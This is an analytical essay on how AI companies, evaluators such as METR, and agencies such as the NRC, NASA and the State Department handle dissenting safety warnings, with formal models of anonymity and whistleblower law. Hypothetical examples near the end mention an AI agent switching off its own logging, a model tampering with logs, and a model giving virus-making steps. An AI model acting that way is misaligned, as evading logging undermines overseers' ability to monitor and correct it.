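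Operational independence is harder to arrange, because nobody can study a company's private systems without the company's help. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access. Donor funding doesn't remove this dependence, because donors support METR largely so that it can investigate frontier models, and it would have much less to offer them if companies stopped giving it access.

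Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff for its largest study. If employees at an AI company believe that speaking frankly to an evaluator can end their careers, the evaluator will learn less, even with the same contract and access to documents. The alleged reason for Korbak's dismissal is therefore a problem for METR as well as for him.

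### Who edits the findings

Companies usually read an evaluator's work before the public does, but the terms vary. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the result. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic redact any part of the review or veto all of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made small changes to the wording and method after hearing the company's comments, but did not change its conclusions.

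METR had asked for agreements that would allow only redactions, and in November it published a study on roughly those terms. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for over eleven weeks, with internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

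Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

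Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves to be taken seriously. If the danger is that AI development is moving too fast, publishing details that help others move faster would make it worse. Anthropic also gave METR what METR called "unprecedented access", and it might share less next time if it couldn't withhold anything. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and readers can't tell which redacted passages would have helped a rival.

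Earlier redactions seem to have mattered much less. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined five redactions by Anthropic, four of them to protect intellectual property, and judged that disclosing the material would have hurt the company without helping the public understand the risk much better. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, who works there, listed what METR had left out, such as some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and explained that none of it affected the conclusions.

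The missing evidence mattered more in November because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's report and form their own views. She argued that publishing the evidence also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing an overly friendly one.

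A redaction rule can therefore hinder dissent more than agreement, even if the company applies it evenly. Few people ask an evaluator for proof when it agrees that a model is safe, but when it disagrees, sceptics ask for evidence that it can't show them. Like Thiokol's engineers, it has to make its case without part of the data, although in METR's case the data exist and the authors have seen them.

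The assessment still led many people to expect faster progress, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary published four days later. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and wished it had redacted less, but accepted the redactions if they were necessary to get a report at all. He also suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

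### METR disagrees in public

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about the report Anthropic had issued in August. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly already crossed.

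Part of the dispute was about differences between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

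The public statement may have been Anthropic's honest best guess, but it didn't tell readers about the doubt around that guess, much as a committee that announces a single view leaves an overseer unaware of its members' doubts. METR could tell readers about some of that doubt because it had seen both versions and could publish.

Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had now met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. So the announcement doesn't settle who was right about July, though it brought the company closer to METR's position.

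METR had earlier objected to the evidence in Anthropic's February report, accepting the report's conclusion only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published a second review covering them alongside the original. This outside objection seems to have led to a correction, and the public can read what METR thought before and after.

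These cases are good evidence that an evaluator can contradict Anthropic in print and keep working with it. METR published its criticism of the February report in May, and by October it had wider access than before. If METR faced any negative consequences for the criticism, they are hard to see from outside.

These cases are a fairly gentle test, however, because each time METR accepted that the immediate risk was low and disputed the reasoning, the evidence or the threshold. It hasn't yet had to tell the public that Anthropic was about to release a catastrophically dangerous model, which would harm the company far more than a correction. If retaliation grows with the severity of a finding, as in the earlier model, an evaluator can't infer from mild disagreements what would happen after a grave one. METR is also unusually well known, and a company that shut it out would attract attention.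 Less prominent evaluators might not have that protection.

### Measuring who holds back

The dismissals, exit agreements and redactions are documented, even where people dispute the motives. The chilling effect is an inference from them. Measuring it would require asking staff, in a way they trust, whether they have kept concerns to themselves.

Boeing came close to measuring the cost of dissent in a 2016 survey, in which 29 percent of its authorised representatives were worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published an equivalent. Anthropic surveyed 16 staff about what its model could do, and the company could trace their answers. Results like these can't show how many employees would have answered differently if their answers had been untraceable.

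Social scientists use list experiments to ask sensitive questions. Half of the staff, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, such as "In the past year I kept a safety concern to myself." If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.1, about 20 percent of staff have kept a concern to themselves, and nobody knows which ones. The margin of error would be about 28 percentage points with 100 people in each group and about 9 with 1,000 in each, so the method could work across a whole company but would be too imprecise for a safety team of 30.

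OpenAI could also check its own records for a change around 1 October. If staff raised far fewer concerns in the following months while automated monitors logged about as many incidents as before, that would suggest people were holding back. The comparison would be hard to interpret, because that autumn's resignations, press attention and changes to the safety teams could also have affected how much people reported. Comparing groups of staff would help, because if employees believe Korbak's account, reports should fall most steeply among those who deal with outside evaluators.

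## Should dissenters be named, anonymous or revealed only as a group?

An AI company could use a list experiment to learn that a fifth of its staff have kept a safety concern to themselves, but not what those concerns are. An overseer has to hear a concern to act on it, and she usually wants to know who raised it. With a name, she can ask how the reviewer ran a test, check whether the reviewer owns shares in the company and look up how their earlier warnings turned out. An institution also needs names to refund a deposit or credit someone for being right. But a manager whose launch is in danger can use the same name to keep the reviewer off the next project.

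### Guessing the author in a team of six

Suppose six people evaluate a model and one of them sends an unsigned warning. A manager who knows nothing else has a one in six chance of guessing the author. Usually he knows more, such as who ran the test and who argued about it in the last meeting. If only two people opened the log quoted in the warning, his chance is at least one in two.

In the threshold model, the reviewer gains 10 from a correct warning and loses 2 in reputation from a mistaken one. Suppose also that she expects to lose 5 through retaliation if people know the warning is hers, and that 4 of the 10 is credit she can't claim for an unsigned warning.

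| Type of warning | How sure she must be before she gives it |
|---|---|
| Signed | 58% |
| Unsigned, 1 in 6 chance that people identify her | 18% |
| Unsigned, 1 in 2 chance | 50% |
| Unsigned, but everyone knows it is hers | 88% |

Anonymity helps the dissenter a great deal if the manager can only guess at random who she is, but very little if he has an even chance of identifying her. Once that chance passes 60 percent, she would do better to sign, because by staying anonymous she still risks retaliation and gives up the credit. This comparison assumes that the overseer takes unsigned warnings as seriously as signed ones. If the overseer acts on unsigned warnings only half as often, the 18 percent in the table becomes 35 percent.

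The reviewer could leave out the details that identify her, but those details are often the evidence. Anonymity protects her better from strangers than from people who know her, who are usually the ones best placed to punish her. If a company published that one of six reviewers disagreed, few readers could work out which one.

### Naming the experts but not their conflicts

In *Anonymous Accountability*, Lukyanov and Salakhov keep every report signed but hide who has a conflict of interest. In their model, each expert on a panel leans towards one answer for a reason an auditor can verify, such as having worked for the company that makes the product. Leanings in either direction are equally common. Each expert also sees some evidence. If it points against her leaning, she must choose which to follow, and going against her leaning has a private downside that varies in size from person to person.

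The experts file sealed, signed reports at the same time, and nobody may abstain. Under a rule announced in advance, the auditor then publishes nothing, each expert's leaning (attribution), or only the number of experts who lean each way (the count). An outsider then makes a decision. After the truth becomes known, the audience revises its opinion of each expert's ability.

Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that the outsider learns exactly as much about the truth from the count alone as from attributed reports, as long as the experts behave the same way under both. Suppose two experts lean in opposite directions, and one reports "dangerous" while the other reports "safe". Either both followed their leanings or both went against them. In both cases the reports cancel out, so it doesn't matter which expert had which leaning.

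The same thing happens in a panel of six. Suppose danger and safety are equally likely at the start, and each expert's evidence is right 70 percent of the time. When the evidence contradicts an expert's leaning, the expert follows it half the time. Suppose also that four of the six report danger.

| Experts who lean towards "dangerous" | Probability of danger |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 49% |

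These figures stay the same however the leanings are distributed among the six names. An outsider who didn't know the leanings would put the probability at 69 percent in all three cases and would sometimes be badly wrong.

The result depends on leanings distorting reports in a regular way. Lukyanov and Salakhov give a counterexample with two experts whose leanings affect them differently. Starting from even odds, the same two reports and the same count imply a 35 percent chance of danger in one case, and 77 percent if the experts' leanings are swapped.

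Experts also gain more from candor under some rules than others. Lukyanov and Salakhov calculate the career reward for following evidence against one's leaning, which is how much the expert can expect the audience's opinion of her to improve. They do this near pooling, where nearly every expert simply reports her leaning. In large panels, the rewards under attribution, secrecy and the count are in the ratio 1:4:5.

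Attribution does worst because it gives experts an excuse. If an expert with a known leaning follows it and is wrong, the audience assumes a biased expert of any ability would have said the same, so it barely lowers its opinion of her. If she goes against her leaning, she looks able when she is right and less able when she is wrong, and the two balance out on average. So she gains little by being candid. Under secrecy the audience can't excuse her errors as bias, so being right matters more, and following the evidence makes her right more often.

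With the count, the audience knows how many experts lean each way but has to guess which ones. If 25 of 50 experts lean towards danger and 26 report it, at least one must have reported against her leaning. Each report therefore affects how the audience interprets the others, and in large panels this raises the reward a little above its level under secrecy.

These ratios compare very small rewards. If half the experts are right 80 percent of the time and half 60 percent, and experts follow conflicting evidence one time in ten, the paper's formulas imply that following the evidence raises the audience's estimate of the probability that an expert is able by an average of 0.2 percentage points under attribution and 0.8 under secrecy. The gap narrows as experts become more candid, and disappears if they always follow the evidence.

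For a panel of six, the experts' incentives under attribution, secrecy and the count are in a ratio of about 1:4:3.4. The count is still much better than attribution, but secrecy is slightly better than the count for any panel of fewer than ten. The overseer of a small panel therefore has to choose between somewhat more candid reports and knowing how to interpret them. In larger panels, under some conditions, the count lets some experts follow their evidence when everyone would just report the overseer's leaning under attribution or secrecy. The count can't have this advantage with fewer than ten experts under the conditions Lukyanov and Salakhov study, and even in larger panels everyone may still report her leaning.

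This all assumes that the truth comes out, which is doubtful when a company heeds the warning. If it never does, the reward near pooling vanishes under both attribution and secrecy. If only the number of dissenters is revealed, experts can still partly vindicate one another, because several unexpected reports together suggest real evidence. In large panels, this preserves three quarters of the reward that secrecy offers when the truth comes out. In a panel of six, it preserves about 43 percent. This is promising for AI safety, but it shows only that an incentive exists. Lukyanov and Salakhov don't claim that it would be enough to make experts tell the truth.

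An evaluator's leaning might come from holding shares in the company or from relying on donors who worry about AI. Disclosing only the number of evaluators with such ties wouldn't hide who they are in a team of six inside a company, where everyone probably knows who has shares. The rule would suit a larger panel of outsiders whose ties are less well known. It wouldn't protect anyone from an angry manager, since every report would still name its author.

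### Signing only if enough others sign

*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) describes a scheme to protect dissenters from retaliation. People privately sign a statement, and an administrator publishes all their names together once enough have signed. If too few sign, the administrator publishes nothing and destroys the list. Staff at AI companies could have used this scheme to collect signatures for a letter like "Right to Warn".

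The contract helps only if speaking out is safer when more people do it. In Cashman's model, a committed core takes part whatever happens, while other supporters would like to speak but fear being exposed in a small crowd. Each of these other supporters has slightly different information about how favourable conditions are, on a scale from 0 to 1. When conditions are better, both the core and the pool of possible supporters are larger.

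In Cashman's numerical example, people outside the core speak openly only when conditions are above 0.643, and would sign the contract above 0.618. If every level of conditions were equally likely, the contract would change the outcome only about 2.5 percent of the time, but its effect in those cases is large. At 0.63, only the core, 48 percent of the relevant population, would speak openly. With the contract, everyone available would sign, and 70 percent would appear on the published list.

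A small increase in the burden of signing would also erase the advantage. The example sets this burden at 0.02, compared with the 0.4 a person gains from having her name on the statement. It covers the effort of verifying her identity and checking that the scheme is sound, and she bears it even if the list is never published. The contract's cutoff would fall to 0.582 if the burden were 0.01, but at 0.03 the cutoff would be 0.647, and people would do better to speak openly.

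The core matters because nobody wants to take on the burden of signing a list that may never reach its threshold. In good enough conditions the core can reach the threshold alone, so people who receive encouraging information know that signing is worthwhile. People with less encouraging information can then count on them to sign, and so on down to the cutoff. Former employees who have already criticised a company might provide such a core. But if the core is always large enough to reach the threshold, the contract adds the burden of signing and protects nobody.

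Signers must also trust the administrator, who might be collecting names for their employer. Cashman derives how much trust they need. In his example, at conditions of 0.63, a signer would have to be more than 99 percent sure that the contract was genuine, partly because she gains so little there and partly because a leak would expose her alongside only the core. An independent law firm, regulator or ombudsperson could hold the list. Trustees could also hold it in an encrypted form that none of them could read alone, but somebody would still have to build and audit that system.

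The contract can fail in other ways. Someone may sign in bad faith and renounce the statement as soon as it appears. If the others need four names to be safe and one person might back out, the administrator has to wait for five. The employer may also hear about a failed attempt and start looking for the organisers, even without seeing any names. And a larger group may be no safer. Whatever its reasons, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in the autumn of 2026, which shows that a company can be willing to lose that many.

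A signature threshold works poorly in a team of six. If four people have to sign, the contract can reveal that most of the team was privately worried, but it will never publish a view that only one or two of them hold. A threshold of two would let a pair of dissenters publish their view, but being named alongside one other person offers little protection.

### Waiting for a second complaint

The contract resembles an older proposal in *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012). An escrow agent is a third party who holds something until agreed conditions are met. Ayres and Unkovic focused mainly on sexual harassment at universities, where a victim may be willing to support someone else's complaint but not to make the first one. Under their scheme, she deposits her complaint with the agent, who forwards it only after receiving another complaint against the same person.

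A complainant who doesn't know whether anyone else has complained can't be copying an earlier complaint. If two people separately describe the same behaviour, investigators therefore have good reason to believe both. Public complaints lack this advantage because later accusers may have heard what earlier ones said. Independent reports from two reviewers that a model had tampered with its logs would be equally useful.

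The drawback is that a complaint with no match stays with the agent. Ayres and Unkovic simulated professors who harass between one and four students, using guesses based on informal conversations with professors and students. They assumed that 10 percent of victims would complain first if there were no escrow. With an escrow, 5 percent of that group would use it instead of complaining openly, as would 15 percent of those who would otherwise have kept quiet. The escrow raised the average chance that a harasser would face investigation from 27.3 to 31.2 percent, but lowered it from 10 to 9.5 percent for a harasser with only one victim. About three quarters of the complaints in escrow never found a match.

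The improvement depends heavily on few people switching from open complaints to deposited ones. If half of those who would have complained openly switched, the chance of investigation would fall from 34 to 33 percent even for a harasser with four victims. Ayres and Unkovic would let victims complain directly even after depositing a complaint, which reduces the harm but doesn't remove it.

A danger that only one reviewer on a safety team notices is like a harasser with only one victim. Suppose each of six reviewers has a 30 percent chance of noticing a particular fault, independently of the others, and that everyone who notices it makes a deposit. The chance that at least one reviewer notices is 88 percent, but the chance that two or more do is only 58 percent. In the remaining 30 percent of cases, exactly one reviewer notices, so the agent has a correct warning and does nothing with it. The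 problem is worse if reviewers specialise, because a biologist may notice a danger that none of her colleagues could have.

Reports can also be poor evidence when people make them only because they expect others to. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2019) study a person who may abuse several others and would be severely punished if convicted. Victims then want to report when they think others will, which can make their reports almost uninformative and abuse common. One remedy in the paper is a milder punishment. By analogy, two matching warnings might be more reliable if they led to an investigation than if they automatically cancelled a launch.

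### Hiding whether anyone warned

An overseer can also protect a reviewer by making it unclear whether anyone gave a warning. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, study an overseer who relies on a whistleblower's reports, while the suspect threatens to retaliate if the overseer intervenes. If the overseer responds too readily to reports, her interventions reveal who has spoken. The suspect can then target his threats precisely, and the reports stop. If she intervenes somewhat at random, he has more trouble telling whether anyone reported him.

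Suppose teams of six reviewers carry out 1,000 evaluations, and in 100 of them one reviewer privately warns the overseer. If she investigates only those 100, the manager can infer from any investigation that someone on the team warned her. If she also investigates 300 of the other 900, chosen at random, only a quarter of her investigations follow a warning. For a manager who suspects all six reviewers equally, the chance that any particular one warned her then falls from 17 to about 4 percent. If he has a main suspect and would have been right about half the time, the chance that this reviewer warned her falls from 50 to 12.5 percent.

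He could still threaten to punish his suspect whenever an investigation begins. But to keep that threat believable, he would have to carry it out after 400 investigations instead of 100, and in 300 of them nobody would have warned anyone. He would lose good staff, and those who remained would learn that keeping quiet didn't protect them.

The 300 extra investigations are expensive if each takes weeks. The overseer could save money by ignoring some warnings at random, which would also make her actions harder to interpret, but she would then miss real dangers. Extra investigations may instead find faults that nobody reported, and they let her estimate how many warnings are missing.

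In a small team, the overseer also has to disguise what she is looking for. If her investigators go straight to a log that only one person has read, the random investigations won't hide who gave the warning. The investigators would need to examine the same kinds of records every time, whether or not they had received a warning.

A company that releases only a few models a year has too few evaluations for random selection to hide much. It could instead have someone from outside the team's management interview all six reviewers separately before every release. The interviewer would know who had said what and could ask for evidence, while the manager would learn nothing from seeing that a reviewer had been interviewed. He might still guess who had raised a concern if the company then delayed the release because of something only one reviewer could have known.

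## Which formal channels and laws have protected dissenters?

An interviewer can keep a reviewer's name from her manager, but someone with authority still has to respond to her concern. Some US government agencies have had formal procedures for handling dissent since the 1970s. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that some of these procedures only bring a disagreement to leaders' attention, while others require the agency to reach a conclusion about it. Whistleblower laws may give a dissenter a remedy if her employer punishes her for speaking, but they don't guarantee her a hearing.

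### A panel for nuclear dissent

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear power plants, set up its Differing Professional Opinion programme in 1980, a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. Employees and contractors can use it to dispute a position the agency has already adopted. NRC (2023) sets out the current procedure:

1. The dissenter normally talks to her managers first. If that fails, she files a form explaining why she disagrees and what could happen if the agency doesn't change its position. She can also suggest people for the review panel.
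2. A programme manager screens the form within about ten business days and may try to settle the matter informally.
3. A panel, normally of three people, takes the case. One comes from her list, none should have authority over her, and as far as possible none helped to form the disputed position.
4. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with her, investigates and writes a report.
5. An office director, a regional administrator or one of their deputies makes the decision and explains it. The panel's report isn't binding.
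6. An employee, but not a contractor, can appeal, usually to the agency's executive director for operations.

The agency aims to decide within 135 business days and to settle any appeal within another 77, almost ten months in total. The panel is supposed to ignore the dissenter's qualifications and motives, so risking her career doesn't strengthen her case. She can hide her name from everyone except a manager who files the form for her.

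Since 2006 NRC staff have also been able to object formally to a draft before it becomes the agency's position. Between 2010 and 2018 they used this simpler procedure almost 15 times a year, compared with just over three differing professional opinions a year.

Dissent does sometimes change policy at the NRC. In 2019 an employee who had objected to the agency's position on reactor fuel lost at first, but on appeal won policy changes and praise from the executive director.

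But many users say they suffered for it. In a 2016 survey that POGO cites, every respondent who had filed a differing professional opinion reported negative consequences, such as losing responsibilities or being left out of meetings. In 2013, 75 percent of respondents who had objected to drafts said they received a worse performance rating as a result. These percentages represent very few people. NRC officials released a study of reprisals in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) but blacked out the users' response rates, because with so few users the figures might have identified them.

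That study concluded that fear of reprisal may keep staff quiet, but that the data didn't conclusively show reprisals to be pervasive. For example, an employee might wrongly blame her dissent for a cancelled training course. Even so, colleagues who hear her story may decide not to object.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, surveys found that only 15 percent of NRC staff would be willing to raise a safety concern through the programme. Some of the others may prefer to talk to their manager. Harrison (2018), in a review for the agency titled *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, warned that the number of filings doesn't measure how well the programme works, because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. One regional manager who filed a dissent complained that senior executives had called such filings "nuclear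 bombs", which is a more direct sign of the programme's reputation.

### NASA's chain of appeal

NASA created its dissent procedure after the loss of Columbia. In 2020 it changed the name from "dissenting opinion" to "formal dissent", because the old name implied that a dissent could rest on something other than data. Under NASA (2020), the two sides write down the facts they agree on, then their separate positions and recommendations, and present them together to the next level of management. Managers at least two levels above the original decision must hear of the dispute. This rule might have brought the Thiokol engineers' objection to the shuttle programme's manager. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal as far as the NASA Administrator, and a NASA centre's director can speed up urgent cases.

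She also gets help from people outside the project. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes how NASA's "technical authorities", who are senior engineers, safety officers and medical officers, guide her through the process. The engineering and safety staff have funding and reporting lines separate from the project's, so a delayed launch threatens them less than it does the project's managers.

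NASA expects dissenters to bring a well-supported argument and rejects "vague or unyielding opposition". Requiring evidence is a sensible way to discourage weak objections, but it can exclude someone who is still trying to get that evidence, as Rodney Rocha was when he requested photographs of Columbia.

How often the procedure works is hard to tell, because POGO found no central record of cases, although at least two had reached the head of the agency. Since 2020 each centre has had to keep its own list. NASA's separate anonymous safety reporting system started in 1987 and had received at least 808 reports by 2020, almost 25 a year. Staff post reports to a contractor, who removes identifying details before passing the reports on.

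The right to appeal didn't prevent people at NASA from going quiet in 2024. After thruster problems on Boeing's Starliner capsule, which had carried two astronauts to the space station, NASA had to decide whether it was safe to bring them home in it. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, quotes investigators who found that programme leaders seemed to have made up their minds before hearing everyone, which led to "organizational silence". One person they interviewed recalled people asking, "Why bother?" Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* also describes yelling in meetings and says colleagues berated safety engineers on muted microphones.

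Still, the doubters had some success. Officials outside the programme stepped in to make sure it did more analysis, and NASA sent the capsule back empty. The capsule landed without trouble, though that doesn't prove the doubters wrong.

Appealing up the hierarchy is less useful when the dispute is with the person at the top. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former NASA employees addressed a formal dissent to the agency's interim administrator, objecting to sweeping cuts, Flying reported. He was the last person in the chain of appeal, and the changes they opposed came from the White House.

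### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department began its Dissent Channel during the Vietnam War. *The State Department Dissent Channel*, a history from the American diplomats' association (AFSA), recounts that the first instructions, from 1971, didn't require anyone to act on a dissent. The head of a staff forum objected, and in 1972 the department made its Policy Planning Staff responsible for the messages.

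A diplomat sends her message to that office, bypassing her superiors. The office has two working days to acknowledge it and 30 to 60 to send a substantive reply, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). No independent panel reviews the message, and nobody has to decide who is right. Former staff told POGO that replies sometimes just repeat existing policy. One diplomat who challenged American strategy in Iraq learned much later that officials had seen merit in his message, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

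The channel receives an average of almost nine messages a year, with a record of 33 in 1977, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023). The Congressional Research Service concluded from the few public examples that the messages may rarely affect policy. But the department keeps most of them secret, so outsiders may not see some successes. The Foreign Service Journal argues that strong dissents have influenced leaders' thinking about the same problem years later. In 2013 David Holmes wrote that the department's divided authority over Afghanistan and Pakistan was hurting its diplomacy, and his message reportedly reached the secretary of state and led leaders to reconsider.

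The State Department bans retaliation, but the ambassadors who retaliated in two confirmed cases received little or no punishment. In 1978 a department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against a labour officer in Australia who was pushed into retirement after using the Dissent Channel. The board removed bad ratings from the officer's file but imposed no penalty, and the ambassador stayed in office for three more years. In 1994 the ambassador to Ireland retaliated against two subordinates and received only a formal reprimand. The inspector general didn't substantiate the most recent formal allegations that POGO found, from 2014 and 2015.

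Retaliation may also be too subtle to prove. The department dismisses diplomats who aren't promoted in time, so a few poor assignments can end a career. One retired diplomat said he had advised a colleague not to use the channel unless "this is the issue of her career". Someone who thinks she can dissent only once will wait for a case she is sure about, which makes early warnings less likely.

The State Department's *Post Organization* (2026), a chapter of its staff manual, still promises diplomats that they can use the dissent channel "without fear of pressure or penalty". However, the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints, told POGO that nobody had yet tested whether whistleblower law protects people who use a dissent channel.

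### A dissent that everyone could read

A written dissent can reach decision-makers without changing their decision. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons, and most judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote in the estimate that the evidence didn't make a compelling case, and it doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium. Congress authorised the use of force about ten days later, and the invasion began in March 2003. Inspectors later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

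The bureau was arguing that the majority was too alarmed, which is the opposite of a safety warning. Its objection was also weakened in the unclassified version, which said only that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, without identifying them or giving their reasons. The bureau was right about only part of the case for war, since it shared the mistaken belief that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Leaders might still have invaded if they had accepted its nuclear dissent, but unlike an NRC official, they never had to explain why they rejected it.

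### When colleagues won't back a report

A dissenter who keeps her job may still fail because nobody supports her account. Ercole argues that this is why thirty years of reform haven't fixed whistleblowing in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The usual remedies protect the person who reports a problem or put pressure on managers. They do little for colleagues who could confirm her report but would expose their own conduct to investigators by doing so.

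Suppose a nurse reports unsafe care, and managers will uphold her report only if at least half of her colleagues back it. In Ercole's model, a colleague who is torn between backing the report and staying silent thinks there is an even chance that enough others will back it. With invented numbers, if managers uphold the report, a colleague who backs it gains credit equal to the problem's severity, minus 1 for her time and 4 for the scrutiny of her conduct. If they reject it, she ends up 3 worse off than if she had stayed silent. She therefore backs the report only if the severity is at least 8. When the severity is 6, nobody backs the report and managers reject it.

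Protecting the nurse from punishment changes only her decision to report, not those numbers. Suppose an upheld report is worth 10 to her, reporting takes effort worth 2, and a rejected report brings a punishment of 8. She then needs a 56 percent chance of success before she will report, compared with 20 percent if there is no punishment. So more nurses may report problems of severity 6, but managers will still uphold none of those reports.

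This happens only if the nurses are unsure of their chances or overestimate them. A nurse who knew managers would reject her report would stay silent even with full protection, because reporting still takes effort.

The result also depends on managers needing witnesses. A workplace inspector can examine a dangerous machine even if no one testifies. Likewise, an AI company that keeps complete logs and lets investigators read them would depend less on colleagues having the courage to testify.

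Ercole proposes three remedies:

- An amnesty for colleagues who give evidence, modelled on the leniency that competition authorities offer to members of a cartel. In the example, this removes the 4 for scrutiny, so colleagues would back reports of severity 4 or more.
- Publication of what each named NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals or other services) did with its reports.
- A prompt investigation whenever colleagues seem to have plotted to discredit a reporter, even before anyone settles the original report.

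Publication matters because managers change jobs often. A new manager inherits files marked "unsubstantiated" that don't show whether anyone investigated. Suppose she thinks the hospital properly investigates half of all reports. She also thinks 80 percent of reports are genuine in a hospital with a healthy reporting culture, and 40 percent in one without. If she starts by giving her hospital a 50 percent chance of having a healthy culture, five such files will lower her estimate to 19 percent, even if her predecessors ignored all five reports. She will then take the next report less seriously.

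All of this is theoretical. Ercole takes examples from inquiries into NHS scandals, but they can't show that an amnesty would work. An amnesty might also excuse people who had done serious harm.

### What the law covers

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal protections mostly cover people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers aren't illegal.

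California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against some employees who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

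California's AI law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out contractors and engineers on other teams who discover a danger. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him for talking to METR, an outside evaluator. The law wouldn't clearly cover that, because outside evaluators aren't on the list of people an employee can safely warn.

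SB 53 gives employees more help in proving retaliation. Once an employee shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees nationwide who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. This version would also cover contractors, according to Sayidali and colleagues, and both measures were still proposals when they wrote in August.

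The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen. It does not cover warnings about dangers that break no rule. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a reviewer could often present her concern as a suspected breach. A reviewer working in San Francisco for an American company might find the directive's protection hard to use.

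### Which early warnings fall short

Each of these thresholds works as a burden of proof, because the dissenter must judge whether her evidence meets it before she speaks. The table gives a rough reading of how four invented warnings would fare if a safety employee made them, though courts could see them differently.

| Warning | SB 53 | Federal proposals | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent has twice switched off its own logging, and nobody knows why | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Covered only if she suspects a breach |
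| A model gave a tester most of the steps for making a deadly virus | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered only if she suspects a breach |
| A chatbot may have encouraged several teenagers to harm themselves | Not covered as a catastrophic risk | Probably covered | Covered only if she suspects a breach |
| The company skipped a test that its published safety policy promised | Probably covered | Covered only if this creates a specific danger or breaks federal law | Possibly covered |

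The earliest warning has the weakest protection. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have long applied the "substantial and specific" standard to government employees without requiring a catastrophe. That makes the federal proposals much broader than SB 53. But courts also consider how likely the harm is and how soon it might happen, and a reviewer who has seen two strange incidents can't say much about either. She also may not know whether the fault could hurt five people or 5,000.

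A severity threshold makes some sense, because retaliation may be worst for the gravest warnings. In the earlier retaliation model, an unprotected reviewer reports dangers with a severity below 5 and hides the rest. A law that protected reports of dangers at 5 or above would cover exactly the ones she hides. If protection started at 8, she would still hide dangers between 5 and 8, or exaggerate them to qualify.

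### The case for a high threshold

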